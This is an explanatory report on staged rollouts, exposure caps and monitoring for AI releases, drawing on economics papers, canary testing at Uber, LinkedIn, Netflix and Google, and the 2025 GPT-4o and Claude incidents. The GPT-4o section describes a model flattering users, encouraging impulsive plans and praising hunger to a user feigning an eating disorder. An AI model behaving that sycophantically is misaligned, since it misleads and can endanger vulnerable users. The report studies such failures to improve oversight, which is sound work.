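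The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and it is more willing to take risks because it captures a large part of the gains or bears a small part of the harm. The regulator does not know how large either difference is. It can use taxes, fixed caps or any other rule based on its own information and the path the firm has taken.

The best rule is to limit scaling to the path the regulator would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the limit and may not exceed it. The regulator raises the limit faster or more slowly as scaling and time bring new information.

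Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees higher expected welfare than this limit across everything the firm might know and every degree of risk-seeking their model allows. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can beat the regulator's preferred path, so no guarantee can exceed the value of that path. It is harder to prove that society does at least as well when the firm knows more. Under the limit, such a firm can depart from the path only by going more slowly.

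Society benefits when the firm slows down, as an example shows. Suppose an expansion would bring society a gain or a loss of $10 million, while the firm would gain $20 million or lose $5 million. Holding back is better for society if the probability of a loss is above 50%, but the firm holds back only if it is above 80%. So whenever the firm holds back, the regulator would have done the same with the firm's information.

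A second theorem shows that, if the scale has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, for instance by adding payments that vary below the limit, but the regulator would later have reason to replace them. The adaptive speed limit remains best if waiting also gives people time to develop defences, which the model represents as a chance that a bad technology becomes good.

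In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the same two economists showed that quotas that change with the regulator's beliefs offer a similar guarantee. They compared such rules to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try new products under restrictions, and found that rules without the guarantee can do very badly in the worst case, sometimes with no limit on how badly.

The guarantee does not limit the amount of damage. Its worst case covers what the firm might know and want, but the regulator still judges the technology's danger by its own prior. The theorem still holds if an overconfident regulator sets the limit too high. A fixed exposure cap does not have this weakness. The result also depends on the firm being at least as willing to take risks as society. A company that fears bad publicity more than its users fear the harm could stay below the limit even when society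 would gain from expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

### Partial approval and the release ladder

Drug regulators usually limit a new drug to a small fraction of patients during trials, then permit much wider use on the day of approval, as Manski notes in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007), he proposes partial marketing while long-term trials continue, with wider use as the evidence gets stronger and a final decision when there is enough evidence. In a 2009 article, he argues that this would give patients earlier access to good drugs and give companies more reason to run long studies. Such studies might have limited the damage from Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because long-term use raised the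 risk of heart attacks.

Manski chooses the share of patients by minimax regret, and the same method works for a release. Let *b* be the benefit per task of a harmless version and *w* the net loss per task of the worst version the evidence still allows. If a share *s* of tasks uses the new version, the regret per task is (1 − *s*)*b* if the version is harmless and *sw* if it is as bad as possible. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

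*s* = *b*/(*b* + *w*)

In the pilot example, the benefit is 5 cents per task and each harm costs $1,500. If the 95% bound of 3/(*qm*) is used as the worst possible harm rate, the best share of traffic to send to the new version is *m*/180,000. That share is about 3% after 6,000 resolved tasks without a report, a third after 60,000, and 100% after 180,000.

Limiting a release to a share of traffic does not cap exposure, however. The service in that example handles about 2.7 million tasks a day, so a third of its traffic would produce about 90 harms a day if the harm rate were at the bound. Doubling would have allowed only 120,000 tasks before the next check. Minimax regret permits the faster expansion because the benefit to millions of other tasks offsets those harms. A developer who rejects that tradeoff has to add a separate cap.

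*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) offers an explanation for why commercial releases tend to come in jumps. It treats each upgrade as a real option, an investment that a company can make now or postpone. The company's technical standing drifts at random, and the company can buy either a cheap, easily reversed patch or an expensive "pivot", such as a new base model, that is harder to reverse. Since both have fixed costs, the company does best to wait until its standing reaches a trigger and then jump to a target. A low trigger leads to a patch and a high one to a pivot.

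The company in this model also decides how often to publish performance and safety results. Its best policy is to pause publication for short, announced periods around a major decision. Buhai predicts that published results become fewer and less varied just before a major release, and he proposes ways to test this with release notes and evaluation reports.

The model describes what is profitable for the company and does not include harm to users, so the ladder is not a schedule for safe release. If the prediction is right, an outside body that sets an adaptive limit from published results would have a problem, because those results would stop just before the step that is hardest to reverse. The body would need direct access to the company's monitoring data.

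### Whether slower is better

Economists who study the adoption of AI under unknown harm disagree about the value of delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will cause a disaster at an unknown date, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it when the immediate gain exceeds

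probability that a disaster is coming × arrival rate × chance of being unable to switch back × discounted loss

Every year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. Adoption should therefore begin in the least dangerous sectors and usually speed up later. In one numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability is still about 8%. The example also assumes that half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

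In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also gives more weight to the distant future, so a short delay matters less by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the parameter values are very uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations of the mechanism rather than recommended dates.

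In this model, a firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, and the most dangerous sectors are not necessarily the last to adopt. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. A sandbox can change that order by keeping the most dangerous sectors out until a set date, similar to a staged rollout that starts with low-risk tasks.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares "lab learning" with learning by doing. In lab learning, people learn at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans models learning by doing over two periods, and if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption.

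Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn whether the technology is harmful, adoption would be worthwhile up to a 33% chance of harm. If adoption reveals the harm and people can reverse the adoption, immediate full adoption is best up to a 49% chance. If they cannot reverse it, full adoption is best only up to 21%. The 49% follows from Gans's payoffs, although the formula printed in the 2024 draft has a sign error. Even when adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects more harm than good may want a little adoption to learn whether the technology is harmful.

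For a staged rollout, the disagreement is about how quickly harm surfaces and whether a rollback stops it. If harm surfaces immediately and a rollback stops it at once, learning by doing is the better description, and a slower rollout does not reduce the expected harm. If errors take three weeks to surface, a larger first stage still gives stronger evidence when its results arrive, but it also allows more harm that a rollback cannot undo.

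In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. In practice, this is close to what a cautious developer would do under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. Gans differs from them more sharply on advance restrictions, concluding in another working paper that remedies after the fact, particularly liability, work better in many scenarios. But liability works poorly for harms that victims never notice or cannot trace to an agent.

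### When a cap fails

The worst-case formula is a multiplication, so its result is wrong only if one of its factors is wrong. The loss per exposure is the easier factor to underestimate, because a task can affect people who never used the agent, and some agents have already harmed such people. If an agent can email a customer list of 50,000 people, ten tasks can send 500,000 emails. A limit of 20 recipients per task reduces that to 200, whereas a cap on users would not change it.

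Some losses have no natural limit. An agent with full access to a company's database can destroy or leak everything in it, and the victims' losses may continue for years. A cap on tasks still makes such an event less likely. If it happens once in a billion tasks, the chance of it happening in 10,000 tasks is about one in 100,000. But this calculation requires the probability of a rare event, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. To restore the bound, the developer has to limit what each task can reach, using controls that the agent cannot change. For example, a spending limit enforced by the bank is more reliable than an instruction to spend less than $50. Even a reliable limit per task does not bound the total loss if one task can start others that do not count towards the cap.

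Copies of one model also share its faults. A date, a change to a shared tool or a malicious web page can make every running task fail at once. The worst-case formula allows for this because it assumes that every permitted task goes wrong, but the growth rule does not, because it treats tasks as independent trials. A million tasks without a report in November provide no evidence about a fault that appears on 1 January. Caps on separate products also add up when the products use the same model. If five products each have 21,000 unresolved tasks, 105,000 tasks are exposed to the same fault.

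A small pilot may leave out the people most at risk. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of users, a developer needs about 300 users chosen at random. Even a large pilot may include no children and nobody in a mental health crisis if it consists of employees or volunteers. The cap still limits harm during the pilot, but finding no harm in such a group is no reason to expand to everyone.

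Other harms appear only at scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. Its harm rate rises with exposure, so a bound calculated from a small stage is too low for a large one.

A developer cannot enforce any exposure cap after publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. The developer cannot count the tasks, slow them down or return users to an earlier version. In the growth rule, *r* has no limit at this step, and neither does 3*r*/*q*.

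That leaves open whether a developer should publish. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute for it. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a comparable model by other means, and defenders need 1.43. After one year of withholding, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate publication would therefore increase defenders' access more than that of sophisticated attackers. It would also help opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, and Commey separately counts losses that persist because nobody can recall the published copies. He compares hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, and two forms of immediate publication. Each is best for some input values, and the results depend strongly on the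 ranges he allows.

Early access helps only if defenders finish their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders need three months on average and the developer publishes after six, they have about a 74% chance of finishing in time under Commey's assumptions. The developer can cap exposure during those six months because it still hosts the model. But the evidence it gathers during that period applies to a model with its safeguards in place, and a skilled user can remove those safeguards from the published weights.

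## Simulations and field tests of staged software rollouts

The growth rule and the pilot formula are calculations, but engineers at Uber, LinkedIn, Netflix and Google have tested rollout rules by simulating them, replaying them on old data or using them on live releases. All of these tests involved ordinary software, such as phone apps and websites, rather than AI models or agents. The faults were mostly crashes, slow loading and lost orders, which usually show up within seconds or hours.

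### Uber's three ramp rules

At Uber, an alarm from the mixture test stops the rollout. If there is no alarm, the feature may be sound, or the monitor may have too little data to detect a fault. A separate rule therefore decides how many users get the feature next. Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules.

Under the time-based rule, engineers fix the stages and their length in advance. Under the power-based rule, they set the smallest change they want to detect and the desired probability of detecting it. The rule caps the next stage at the estimated number of users this requires. If the results so far suggest a larger change, fewer users are enough to confirm it, so the next stage is smaller.

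For the risk-based rule, engineers set a loss limit *C* and a probability *R*. The next stage is the largest one for which

probability that the total loss exceeds *C*, given the results so far ≤ *R*

The loss is the number of users on the new version times the average drop in the metric, for example in the share of users who order a trip. The rule combines a prior with the results to estimate this drop and the uncertainty around it. With *R* at 10%, it allows for a drop 1.28 standard deviations worse than the best estimate, because the chance of anything worse is 10%. This gives

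total users allowed = *C* / (estimated drop + 1.28 × standard deviation)

Subtracting the users already exposed gives the size of the next stage.

Suppose the engineers want to avoid losing trips from more than 1,000 users. If the best estimate is no drop, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the rule allows about 78,000 users. If the best estimate is a drop of one point, it allows about 44,000. If the best estimate is no drop and more data halve the standard deviation, the limit doubles from about 78,000 to 156,000.

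The share of users with the feature never falls unless the engineers roll back, and the rule can raise it to at most 50%, where the two groups are equally large and the comparison is most precise. (The printed formula appears to swap the minimum and the maximum, which would make 50% the smallest share, but the text clearly describes it as the largest.) Everyone else gets the feature once the monitor has enough data to detect the smallest change of interest with the chosen probability.

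### What the Uber tests measured

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on synthetic data, in which each session succeeds independently with a probability of 70%, and on a week of real data from a feature that had caused no harm. They ran each rule 200 times on two groups that did not differ, to see how quickly a sound version would reach everyone. They then artificially changed the metric in one group by 5% on average, in the real data as well as the synthetic data, and ran each rule another 200 times to see how quickly the monitor would detect the change.

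The slow fixed schedule had daily stages of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The fast one went to 10% on the second day. Each table cell lists the synthetic result first and the real-data result second.

| Rule | Hours to detect a fault | Hours to release a sound version | Average loss | Runs over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 63 / 58 | 61 / 67 | 136 / 135 | 5% / 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 55 / 52 | 57 / 63 | 137 / 141 | 9% / 22% |
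| Power-based | 57 / 54 | 52 / 60 | 132 / 124 | 7% / 14% |
| Risk-based | 52 / 44 | 47 / 52 | 136 / 127 | 10.05% / 12% |

On synthetic data, detection took between 52 and 63 hours depending on the rollout rule, but the average loss stayed between 132 and 137. The slow schedule delayed detection by 11 hours compared with the risk-based rule, but the average loss was the same. This fits the earlier result that harm before an alarm does not depend on the speed of the rollout. As before, the loss was similar because the monitor needed roughly the same amount of data under every rule, between 11,500 and 12,100 observations on average.

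The size of the fault matters much more. In Zhao and colleagues' approximation, the number of sessions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the versions. When a metric of 70% changes by 5%, detection takes about 2,700 sessions on each version, and the loss is about 93. A change of 2.5% takes four times as many sessions and doubles the loss.

The test provides limited evidence about rollout speed. Every schedule began at 1% and rose once a day, so none released the feature to everyone at once. There was also no delay in observing outcomes, investigating them or rolling back. Such delays make a fast rollout more harmful, but the test could not show their effect. On real data the average loss varied more, from 124 to 141. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

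Two rules with similar average losses can differ in how often they cause a large loss. On real data, the fast schedule's average loss was 4% higher than the slow one's, but the fast schedule exceeded the loss limit in 22% of runs, compared with 12% for the slow one. A developer who worries mainly about the worst outcomes should therefore compare the whole range of losses.

The risk-based rule exceeded its limit in 10.05% of the synthetic runs and 12% of the real-data runs, against a target of 10%. The 10.05% must be a misprint, since a rate computed from 200 runs can only be a multiple of 0.5%. With so few runs, chance would typically move the result by about two percentage points, so 12% is consistent with the target.

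But the slow schedule exceeded the limit no more often than the risk-based rule, which had the advantage of releasing sound versions 14 to 15 hours sooner. The risk-based rule lets engineers use up the risk they have agreed to accept, which is useful if they chose the limit well. Zhao and colleagues warn that different settings could change the ranking, and they recommend starting with a time-based schedule because it is simple and predictable.

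### A harm budget for the whole rollout

Uber's rule applies *R* separately at each decision, so *R* does not limit the risk over the whole rollout. If four decisions each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 34%. The 2023 algorithm by Li and colleagues instead starts from a harm budget *B* for the whole rollout and a permitted probability δ of exceeding it.

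The developer divides δ among the stages. Stage *t* gets a tolerance Δ*ₜ*, the permitted probability that the rollout exhausts its budget at that stage if it has not done so before. The tolerances must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ*ₜ*) ≥ 1 − δ

at every stage. The proof follows the rollout from one stage to the next. The chance of still being within budget after a stage is at least 1 − Δ*ₜ* times the chance of being within budget before it, and multiplying over all the stages gives at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and there are ten equal stages, each gets a tolerance of 0.51%. A developer can also save tolerance or money for later stages, and does not have to fix the number of stages in advance.

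The next step is to find the largest stage that this tolerance allows. If the new version goes to *m* more users, the expected loss from them is proportional to *m*. Random differences between users add a variance proportional to *m*. Uncertainty about the version's true average effect adds a variance proportional to *m*², because an error in that estimate applies to every user. At the largest permitted stage,

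expected total loss + *z* × √variance = *B*

where *z* is 2.57 for a tolerance of 0.51%. Moving the expected loss to the other side and squaring gives a quadratic equation in *m*, which a computer can solve at once. Without it, the developer would have to simulate a rare event thousands of times for each possible stage size. Squaring can introduce a false solution, so the algorithm checks each one against the original condition. It never assigns more than half the users to the new version, and it assigns none if no stage size meets the condition.

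In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, 500 users arrive at each of ten stages, the budget is 500 units of loss, and δ is 5%. The developer knows almost nothing about either version beforehand. With these settings, the formula allows 13 users to get the new version in the first stage. If their results suggest that the new version is one unit worse per user, the formula allows about 139 in the second stage. It allows about 206 if there is no apparent difference, and the maximum of 250 if the new version looks one unit better. A bad version still expands after the first stage, because a loss of one unit for each of 139 users would use less than a third of the budget.

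Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 rollouts for each of several kinds of outcome. In four cases with a constant effect, including yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with frequent extreme values, the loss exceeded the budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, below the permitted 5%. (The paper prints the effect as an improvement in two of these cases, but the nearly identical results suggest the new version was worse in all four.) When the new version became one unit worse at each stage, the loss exceeded the budget in 18.28% of runs. The algorithm relies on the next stage resembling the earlier ones, which may not happen when a rollout reaches new kinds of users or tasks.

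In another simulation, the new version began two units worse than the old one and improved by half a unit per stage, as it might if engineers fixed it during the rollout. With a small budget and a low tolerance, the rollout could fail to reach 50%. Saving part of the budget for later stages made the rollout faster, because some budget was left when the version became good.

Li and colleagues also compared the algorithm with Thompson sampling, which did not stay within the budget and expanded either too fast or too slowly, depending on a tuning parameter. This is a weak test of the algorithm because Thompson sampling does not account for a budget. A comparison with Uber's risk-based rule would have been more informative.

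A test on a six-stage LinkedIn release used real group averages but, for privacy reasons, simulated data for individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a budget, and it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule for a budget of 1,500 units, of which only 400 were available in the early stages. But the new version did at least as well as the old one at every stage, so the test provides no evidence about whether the algorithm limits damage.

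This algorithm measures loss as a net figure, which is a problem for an AI developer because benefits can offset harms. In the earlier pilot example, a benefit of 5 cents on each of 30,000 tasks would cancel one harm of $1,500, and the budget would appear untouched. Li and colleagues describe a more general version in which the developer can define the cost differently, for example by counting only harms. This version needs simulation at each stage, and they report only preliminary tests of it.

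### When a small trial costs more

LinkedIn staff ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, typically in four stages of about six days each. *SQR*, short for speed, quality and risk (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), describes a rule meant to replace this usual schedule.

They argue that keeping a new version at a small share of users can do more harm than expanding it. Suppose the new version reduces revenue by 1%. With 10% of users, the company can't detect the drop even after two weeks, by which time it has lost 1.4% of a day's revenue. With 50% of users, it can detect the drop in two days, after losing 1% of a day's revenue.

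When the same people keep returning to a site, a slow rollout does more harm before the alarm than a fast one, because a second week adds as much harm as the first but little new evidence. In the calculation for independent harms, the two did equal harm. For almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, running an experiment for longer than a week barely improved its precision. Xu and colleagues asked staff whether 5% of users for two weeks or 10% for one week was more likely to give a significant result. Most chose two weeks, although 10% for one week gave a more precise estimate. Rolling out an agent to a few pilot customers who repeat the same tasks every day would have the same problem.

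LinkedIn's rule defines the risk of a stage as

size of the relative change × share of traffic the feature affects × share of users who get it

Both shares have a minimum value, so a severe fault counts as risky even if it affects very few people. A sequential test compares this risk with a tolerance for each possible rollout size (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%), and the rollout moves to the largest size that passes. LinkedIn allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a version that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a safe one. Xu and colleagues accept this because the company has other ways to find bad experiments quickly. If the test is still inconclusive on day seven, the rollout expands anyway.

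LinkedIn monitors more than 100 metrics in most experiments, and the rollout rule allows expansion if at least 80% of the important ones pass and none clearly fails. Results for a metric that tracks a rare but serious harm could stay inconclusive throughout a rollout and never stop it.

Xu and colleagues replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. In the replay, 71% of them reached half of users, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The rule would have expanded 58% of the experiments beyond the 5% stage after one day, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions.

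The replay shows that the rule saves time, but not that it prevents harm, because nobody had established which of the 484 versions were harmful. All of them had run at 50% for at least a week, so the sample left out any that staff had withdrawn sooner. The rule also treats a large improvement in a metric as a risk, because a rise can be a bad sign. The 29% of versions that it stopped were therefore not necessarily bad releases.

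### Detection within seconds at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* describes two faulty releases at Netflix. The monitor took about 65 seconds to detect the first, which made videos slower to start, and 11 seconds to detect the second, which stopped some devices from playing videos at all. Netflix's earlier tests, designed to analyze the data only once, would have needed 30 minutes or more.

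At Uber, rollouts with quicker detection did no less harm on average, because they reached the required number of users sooner. Netflix detected faults sooner by using a better test on the same traffic, which did reduce exposure. If engineers roll back as soon as the alarm goes off, users spend 65 seconds instead of 30 minutes on the faulty version, which prevents about 96% of the exposures.

The sequential test also raised fewer false alarms than ordinary tests used repeatedly. Netflix's engineers simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions, checking after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two common tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none.

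The test compares whole distributions, so it can detect faults that an average can hide. For example, a new version might make videos start slightly faster for most viewers but much more slowly for a few, without changing the average. Engineers can also set a tolerance and end the trial once the data rule out any larger difference.

This generality requires a lot of data, which matters little when a company records playback events every second. For errors, the Netflix test compares the times between successive errors. If errors are independent, the published formula requires roughly 800 errors on the new version and 400 on the old one to detect a doubled rate, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. That is about 400 excess errors, or ten times the 41 that Lorden's formula gave for a monitor tuned to a doubling, though the ratio is approximate because the two figures are based on different definitions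 of a false alarm. A developer could accept 400 failed video starts, but not 400 leaked medical records. For events that arrive slowly, the engineers suggest comparing the number from each version instead.

The two case studies show that the monitor can catch faults quickly on live traffic. Both describe releases that it caught, so they give no estimate of how often it misses a fault.

### Google's canary practice

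Google advises engineers to begin with a small trial and look only for obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests. A later, larger stage can test for subtler changes. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics, since each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour and a badly chosen definition causes false alarms. A trial should also include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

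*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates these comparisons at Google. The system checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day and needs at least five minutes of data for each. It returns a pass or fail to release tools, so engineers do not have to interpret the statistics.

According to the company's own analysis, the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and groups that do not use it have noticeably more. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because groups that adopt the service may also be more careful in other ways. Davidovič and Beyer's team considered deliberately ignoring some failed checks to measure the effect, but decided that the severity of an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports a similar estimate from the navigation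 app Waze, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

The service also has weaknesses relevant to AI developers. Engineers have sometimes ignored a failed check and released a broken version. The service learns from past releases which failures are normal, so if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually stops flagging it. It also works very poorly for metrics that are usually zero, because it measures relative changes. Google found this easy to work around, but it may matter more for AI releases, since a good AI system should cause no serious harms on most days.

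### How far the results apply to AI

These methods work if outcomes are known before the next stage, harms are frequent and the metric captures the fault. Some AI faults meet all three conditions, such as when a new version of an agent crashes, times out or calls its tools incorrectly. The developer can expect to detect these faults about as quickly as Uber or Netflix would. The same is true of faults in ordinary software that an AI system helped to write. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more AI-written code makes canary releases more important at CloudKitchens, which uses them for over 80% of its service releases.

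The first condition fails when harms take weeks to surface. Under LinkedIn's rule, the typical successful experiment reached half of users in 12 days, so an agent whose harms take 21 days to surface could reach half of users before anyone noticed any harm.

Detecting rare harms takes far more data than detecting the faults in Uber's tests. Suppose the old version of an agent causes one harm per 10,000 tasks and the new one causes two. Zhao and colleagues' approximation then gives about 233,000 tasks on each version before an alarm, compared with 2,700 sessions for a 5% change in a metric of 70%. If the service handles 200,000 tasks a day, the new version gets only 152,000 tasks in the first four days of the five-day schedule. On the fifth day everyone gets the new version, leaving no control group, so the comparison would usually end before the monitor detected the fault.

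Rules that adapt to the data can go wrong even sooner. Both Uber's risk-based rule and Li and colleagues' algorithm can use data from earlier stages to estimate how much outcomes vary. In the running example, the new version handles 2,000 tasks on the first day, and there is a 90% chance of no reports. If none arrive and the developer treats "no report" as "no harm", the estimated harm rate and variation are both zero. Either rule will then allow the new version to handle half of all traffic the next day, which is 100,000 tasks with ten expected harms.

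A developer can avoid this by using the upper bound from the growth rule instead of the estimate, and choosing a stage whose expected harms at that bound fit the budget. The bound stays above zero even when no reports have arrived.

The metric is also less likely to register a fault in an AI system, because developers often measure something less direct than the losses they want to prevent, such as user ratings or completed tasks. Netflix and Uber can measure those losses directly, as playback failures and lost orders.

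The control group can also become unreliable. Google warns that versions sharing databases or other infrastructure can affect each other. If a new agent corrupts files that the old one also reads, both groups perform worse and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate. For an agent, the developer could compare both groups with records from before the release.

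## Chatbot releases that were rolled back or repaired late

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users. The results looked good, so the company released the new version to everyone, but it began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. That summer Anthropic took weeks to find three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. Both companies later published dated accounts detailed enough to divide each detection window into its parts.

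### GPT-4o in April 2025

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. They began the rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that by Tuesday free users had the old version back, but paying subscribers did not yet have it.

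The window therefore lasted about five days. The surfacing delay for the flattery was near zero, since anyone could see it in a single reply. If the rollout and the rollback each moved users at an even pace over a day, each added the equivalent of about half a day at full traffic, while the weekend of observation added two days. More than half of the exposure therefore probably occurred over that weekend, while evidence accumulated.

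The new system prompt left the number of exposures unchanged but was meant to reduce the harm from each one. Staff could apply it before the rollback because it did not require switching models. OpenAI believes the prompt removed much of the negative effect but published no measurement.

### A test with the wrong metrics

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked expert testers to try the model, and ran an A/B test, which compared users given the new version with other users. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user data and has since called that the wrong decision.

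Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but staff would then have known more about the fault than OpenAI's account suggests.

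A small first stage gives no protection if its metrics don't detect the fault. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Testing on a hundred times as many users would have measured the same preference more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in a bad version. A slower rollout would not have helped either, because the data showed the harmful change as an improvement.

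OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards it used in training. It then judged the resulting model partly by the same kind of rating, which made the A/B test even less informative.

The useful evidence came from public complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and the model replied with lines celebrating hunger. Nobody was hurt in either exchange, but both showed what the model might tell someone who was serious. OpenAI has since said that it will let such doubts about a model's replies block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to add an opt-in test phase for some updates so that users can comment directly.

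### Why the number of users does not give the number of victims

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 500 people, and one in 100,000 would be 5,000. OpenAI has published no such rate, and nobody outside the company can calculate one. The 500 million includes people who did not use ChatGPT during those five days or who used a different model.

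The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The excess harm rate counts only the harm that the April update added, so it leaves out any harm that the March version did before that update and after the rollback. Across both versions, users were exposed to sycophantic replies from late March until at least August, when OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default.

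The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not link these cases to the five days in April, and cases that journalists find by searching cannot show how common such crises are. OpenAI was not yet checking conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had very little visibility into the most serious harms.

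After GPT-5 came out, the company examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 500 million users, that would be 350,000 people. They can't all be counted as victims of the update, because some people have these symptoms whether or not they use a chatbot, and the sample came from a later model.

### Claude in August and September 2025

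Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and its software routes each request to a server. On 5 August 2025, this software began sending some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts, which gave worse answers. Two more faults followed three weeks later. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Days |
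|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and broken code in replies | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–10, 17–18 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. The first fault had therefore been active for about three weeks before anyone looked for its cause. Finding and correcting it took perhaps another week. The fix did not reach every server until 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's cloud. The fault lasted about six weeks in total, nearly a third of that after engineers had a working fix.

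Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. On Google's cloud, fewer than 0.0004% of requests went to the wrong servers, so most customers there would have had no problem to report.

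At first the routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which made it hard to detect in overall figures. If a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to produce a complaint, the overall complaint rate rises by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests are misrouted and by 1.6 points when 16% are. The smaller rise is one-twentieth the size, so detecting it from the overall rate takes about 400 (20²) times as much data. Counting complaints separately for each type of server would avoid this problem.

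The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, although nobody had decided to widen a release. Two days earlier, engineers had made a routine change to how traffic was balanced between servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. Because this increase was unplanned, it did not go through the checks of a staged rollout. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. An automatic limit on short requests reaching the long-text servers would have worked whatever the cause of the increase, if someone had been counting those requests.

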